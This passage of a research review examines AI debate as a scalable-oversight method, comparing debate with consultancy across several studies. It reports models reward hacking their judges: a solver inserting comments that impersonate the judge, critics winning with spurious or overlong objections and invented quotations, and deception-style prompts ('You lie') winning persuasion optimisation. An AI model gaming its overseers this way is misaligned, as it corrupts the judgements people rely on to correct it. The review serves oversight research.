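During training, the debater's estimated win rate against its other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points on 433 test questions (p < 0.000001). Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not change. The fall in accuracy that Khan and colleagues saw in consultancy therefore did not recur with a less trusting judge, but greater skill still improved accuracy only in debate.

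The fully trained debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' new tactics worked about as well on an untrained GPT-4o judge, but the consultants' success carried over much less reliably. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of the judge they trained with.

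### Do the debaters need to answer each other?

Arnesen and colleagues also separated several advantages of debate that earlier comparisons had mixed together. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. When the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two assessments, accuracy was 72%. It rose to 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's argument. With actual debate, accuracy was 77%.

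Most of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant therefore came from judges hearing a case for each answer. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that extra rounds didn't help model judges, but it doesn't fit well with the original argument for debate, which is that a lie fails because the opponent can expose it.

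The models may have been poor at refutation. In one published transcript of a debate about why a family is travelling, each debater begins their second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. A judge can't learn much from two matching accusations, even if they sound like rebuttals. Skilled people sometimes rebutted each other effectively, as in the debate about *The Cool War*. Stronger models might be able to do this too, but we can't tell from the experiments with Llama 3.

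### More pressure to win

Later work on the same dataset has optimised debating instructions instead of the model. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, started with 35 short prompts for Qwen 2.5 models, grouped into styles such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. Over 20 generations, they dropped the weaker half of each group and had a model write variations on the rest. In one run with ten questions, prompts with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate judgements, with a correlation of 0.892. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison included a group of prompts that the researchers had deliberately kept bad.

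In another run, with 100 questions, the rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The deception group's starting prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone because it can reward deception.

In the most recent training experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The judge could see the problems, so the experiment doesn't test hidden information, but it does show how heavier training can affect a debate. Without a critic, the solver learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for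 much longer and the solver's best accuracy was about two points higher.

This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. In earlier runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, even when the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues note that they can also keep a critic from explaining a real mistake clearly.

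## Does the benefit survive without the quotations, the assigned sides or the hidden text?

The judge in that maths experiment could at least read the problem and try to solve it. The story debates combine a hidden text with verified quotations and assigned sides. People supervising a real AI system may have none of these, so it matters how much of debate's benefit depends on each.

### Quotations without arguments

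Khan and colleagues ran three versions of debate and consultancy with the same models as in the main experiment. The experts could only quote the story, only argue, or do both, as in the main experiment. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone.

Adding arguments to the quotations therefore made the judge perform worse, which fits the earlier experiment in which excerpts helped human judges but arguments did not. A debater who can only quote has to defend the wrong answer with lines from the story, while one who can also write prose can explain away awkward lines or make things up. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because debates with arguments are more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

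*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* takes this to suggest that verified quotations contribute more to the judge's accuracy than argument does, and questions whether people overseeing much more capable systems would have such a tool. A text search can confirm that a line appears in a story, but not that a proof is sound or a forecast sensible. Khan and colleagues accept that their results hold only where debaters can offer verified evidence. They expect debaters in other fields to cite trusted sources, run simulations or point to experimental data, but note that a model may know things it can't easily cite.

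Debaters who can only use quotations still compete, because each side searches the story for the lines that most help its own answer, much as the players in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment chose which pixels to reveal. The test is evidence against the value of persuasive prose, but it provides little evidence about the value of an opponent. One could measure that by comparing the debaters' quotations with the same number of lines picked by a neutral search program.

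Quotations also can't prove everything. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. In such cases, as with the missing bounty hunters in the alien-ship story, the judge needs argument as well as quotations.

The quotation test used only a model judge, and arguments may help people more than they help a model. In a survey partway through the project, 13 of 16 human judges said they relied mostly on quotations. This shows that quotations matter to people, but not whether people would judge better without the arguments.

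### When the expert chooses a side

Much of the case for debate is that it beats consultancy, which may be easy to beat because the experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* calls consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

A study of claims about COVID-19 shows how much the even split can matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true with help from either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

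The published breakdown implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, consultancy would be as accurate as debate once consultants were right about 70% of the time. The break-even point for Michael and colleagues' human consultants was 86%, so a moderately reliable expert could erase debate's average advantage.

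*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* describes a more direct test, in which the expert argues for the answer it chooses. In "open consultancy" it argues alone, and in "open debate" an opponent defends the other answer. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, which served as the expert, to answer each question directly, then reused the existing transcripts in which it had argued for that answer. Its answers were correct on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

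Judges followed a mistaken consultant much more often than a mistaken debater. In consultancy, they found the expert about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the expert faced an opponent, judges were far better at noticing its mistakes but slightly less likely to agree with it when it was right.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the expert errs. An expert that is right 88% of the time makes about seven correct choices for every mistake, so for each percentage point of accuracy that debate loses on the correct choices, it must gain more than seven on the mistakes to break even. On the hidden-text tasks, debate gained less than this, and open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, while weaker judges did better with consultancy.

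So the objection to the baseline is largely right about average accuracy. But noticing the expert's mistakes also matters if developers use the judge's decisions to train the expert, because the training then rewards each mistake the judge accepts. The researchers consider this perhaps the most important thing for training, and debate had a clear advantage here even though the expert chose its own side.

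When the expert in an open debate chooses the correct answer, the opponent still has to argue against it. This may be why judges became less willing to accept correct answers. They might be less reluctant if the opponent were free to agree.

### Questions the judge can see

The same experiments covered nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three had a hidden text: yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, graduate-level science questions with an expert's explanation that only the debaters could read, and QuALITY. Five gave everyone the same text and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, school maths and the same kind of science questions without the explanation. The ninth used college-level questions with images.

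Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges, one of which was a copy of itself. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

| Judge | Hidden text | Same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

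Even on questions about a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but this is weaker evidence that debate helps when the judge can see the whole question. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can make a capable judge less accurate than it would be alone, so the result may only show that debate does less harm than consultancy.

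Stronger debaters also improved judges' accuracy less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compares five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were somewhat more accurate when debaters had higher Elo ratings. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the ratings were closer together and accuracy barely changed. Best-of-4 seemed to raise a debater's rating, but it didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

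The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half about formal logic and half about common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In the story debates, the usual problem was that the correct side had picked poor quotations. Better debaters can pick better quotations, but they can't do much for a judge who fails to follow a sound objection.

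Khan and colleagues had run into similar trouble before they settled on hidden stories. They had copies of GPT-4 debate questions from ten benchmarks, with another copy as judge. On all but TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, debate was less accurate than the best of several simpler methods, such as having one model reason step by step. On very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did no better on general-knowledge questions with GPT-4's arguments than without them.

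Critics have objected that the title of Khan and colleagues' paper presents a result from one reading task as a general rule that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers. The failed trials support that objection. The paper describes them, but only in an appendix, and a reader who saw just the title would expect debate to work much more widely than it did.

### Is a hidden text a fair substitute for greater ability?

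The disappointing results on other tasks could mean that debate doesn't work very well, or that those tasks are a poor way to test it with current models. The disagreement is partly about what the hidden text is supposed to represent.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* argues that hiding a text from the judge represents too little of the gap between people and very capable AI systems. Such systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, not just have access to a document people haven't read. A judge who lacks a document can understand the missing line once someone quotes it, but one who lacks ability may see all the evidence and still not understand why it matters, as happened in the logic debates.

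Khan and colleagues reply that hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the debate. When the judge can see everything, it can ignore the debaters and work out the answer itself, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether it can learn from them. Hiding the text also lets researchers use their most capable model as the judge. In 2024, weaker models were so easily misled by trivial points that experiments with them often gave confusing results.

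Both arguments seem right, because the two kinds of task measure different things. Hiding the text tests whether a judge can learn from experts it can't trust, while showing the judge the whole problem tests whether it can follow experts who reason better than it does. Success at the first doesn't imply success at the second. Hiding the text also makes improvement easier, because a judge who starts out guessing can gain from almost any genuine information.

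### Facts that people don't know

Human judges have since shown some benefit from debate without a hidden story. In Carro and colleagues' debates about science and technology, the two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had no special text to quote from, and individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. But judges who ignored the debate and guessed again at random would have ended up near 50%, so about half of the rise could have happened without any learning. The final accuracy was only nine points above that of judges who heard a consultant.

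Pooling people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop wasn't quite statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o and two Gemini models didn't change significantly.

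Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The model judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, while the human judges mostly hadn't, so the human experiment still had an information gap even without hidden text. The researchers also suspect that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to gain much, and Gemma too weak to evaluate their arguments. But the study didn't vary the ability gap systematically, and the human judges don't fit the pattern well, since they were presumably the furthest behind and still improved.

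Unlike these judges, the COVID-19 judges already had strong views on the subject. Rahman and colleagues found that those with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was about five points and wasn't statistically significant. Much of debate's advantage came from protecting correct beliefs. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions.

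The researchers also gave model judges personas that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 69.8% for model judges without personas. Carro and colleagues gave models true or false beliefs in a similar way but got lower accuracy, so adding a persona doesn't reliably improve a judge.

### When a critic helps a model judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without hidden text or assigned sides. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another, the critic, can agree or disagree. A weaker judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic, so no model has to argue for an answer it would otherwise reject as false.

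The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. To score the judge, the researchers used macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so that it can't score well just by approving everything. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tried:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
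|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but it was still significant. In all three successful pairs, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones.

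Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic had said. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking after reading the critic's opinion. Because the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs, but developers could still measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

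Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. As in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, most of the benefit came from hearing an independent second opinion, and little or none from the exchange that followed.

That may change when training gives the models a reason to exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment, a rebuttal from the solver added nothing with the ordinary judge. The researchers also tested a weaker judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. This judge was harder to exploit with a critic than without one, and harder still when the solver could reply. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the ordinary judge and only a critic.

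Training also changed how the models argued. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, so it learned to quibble over skipped steps and ambiguous wording.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) with a less encouraging result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became easier to exploit as training went on. Kenton's team notes that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training. Kenton's team thinks this led Wells and colleagues to limit how long the model could reason.

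Even in the more successful experiment, the critic routinely invented quotations when it faced the weakened judge. It swayed the judge easily, although the judge could see both the problem and the solution.
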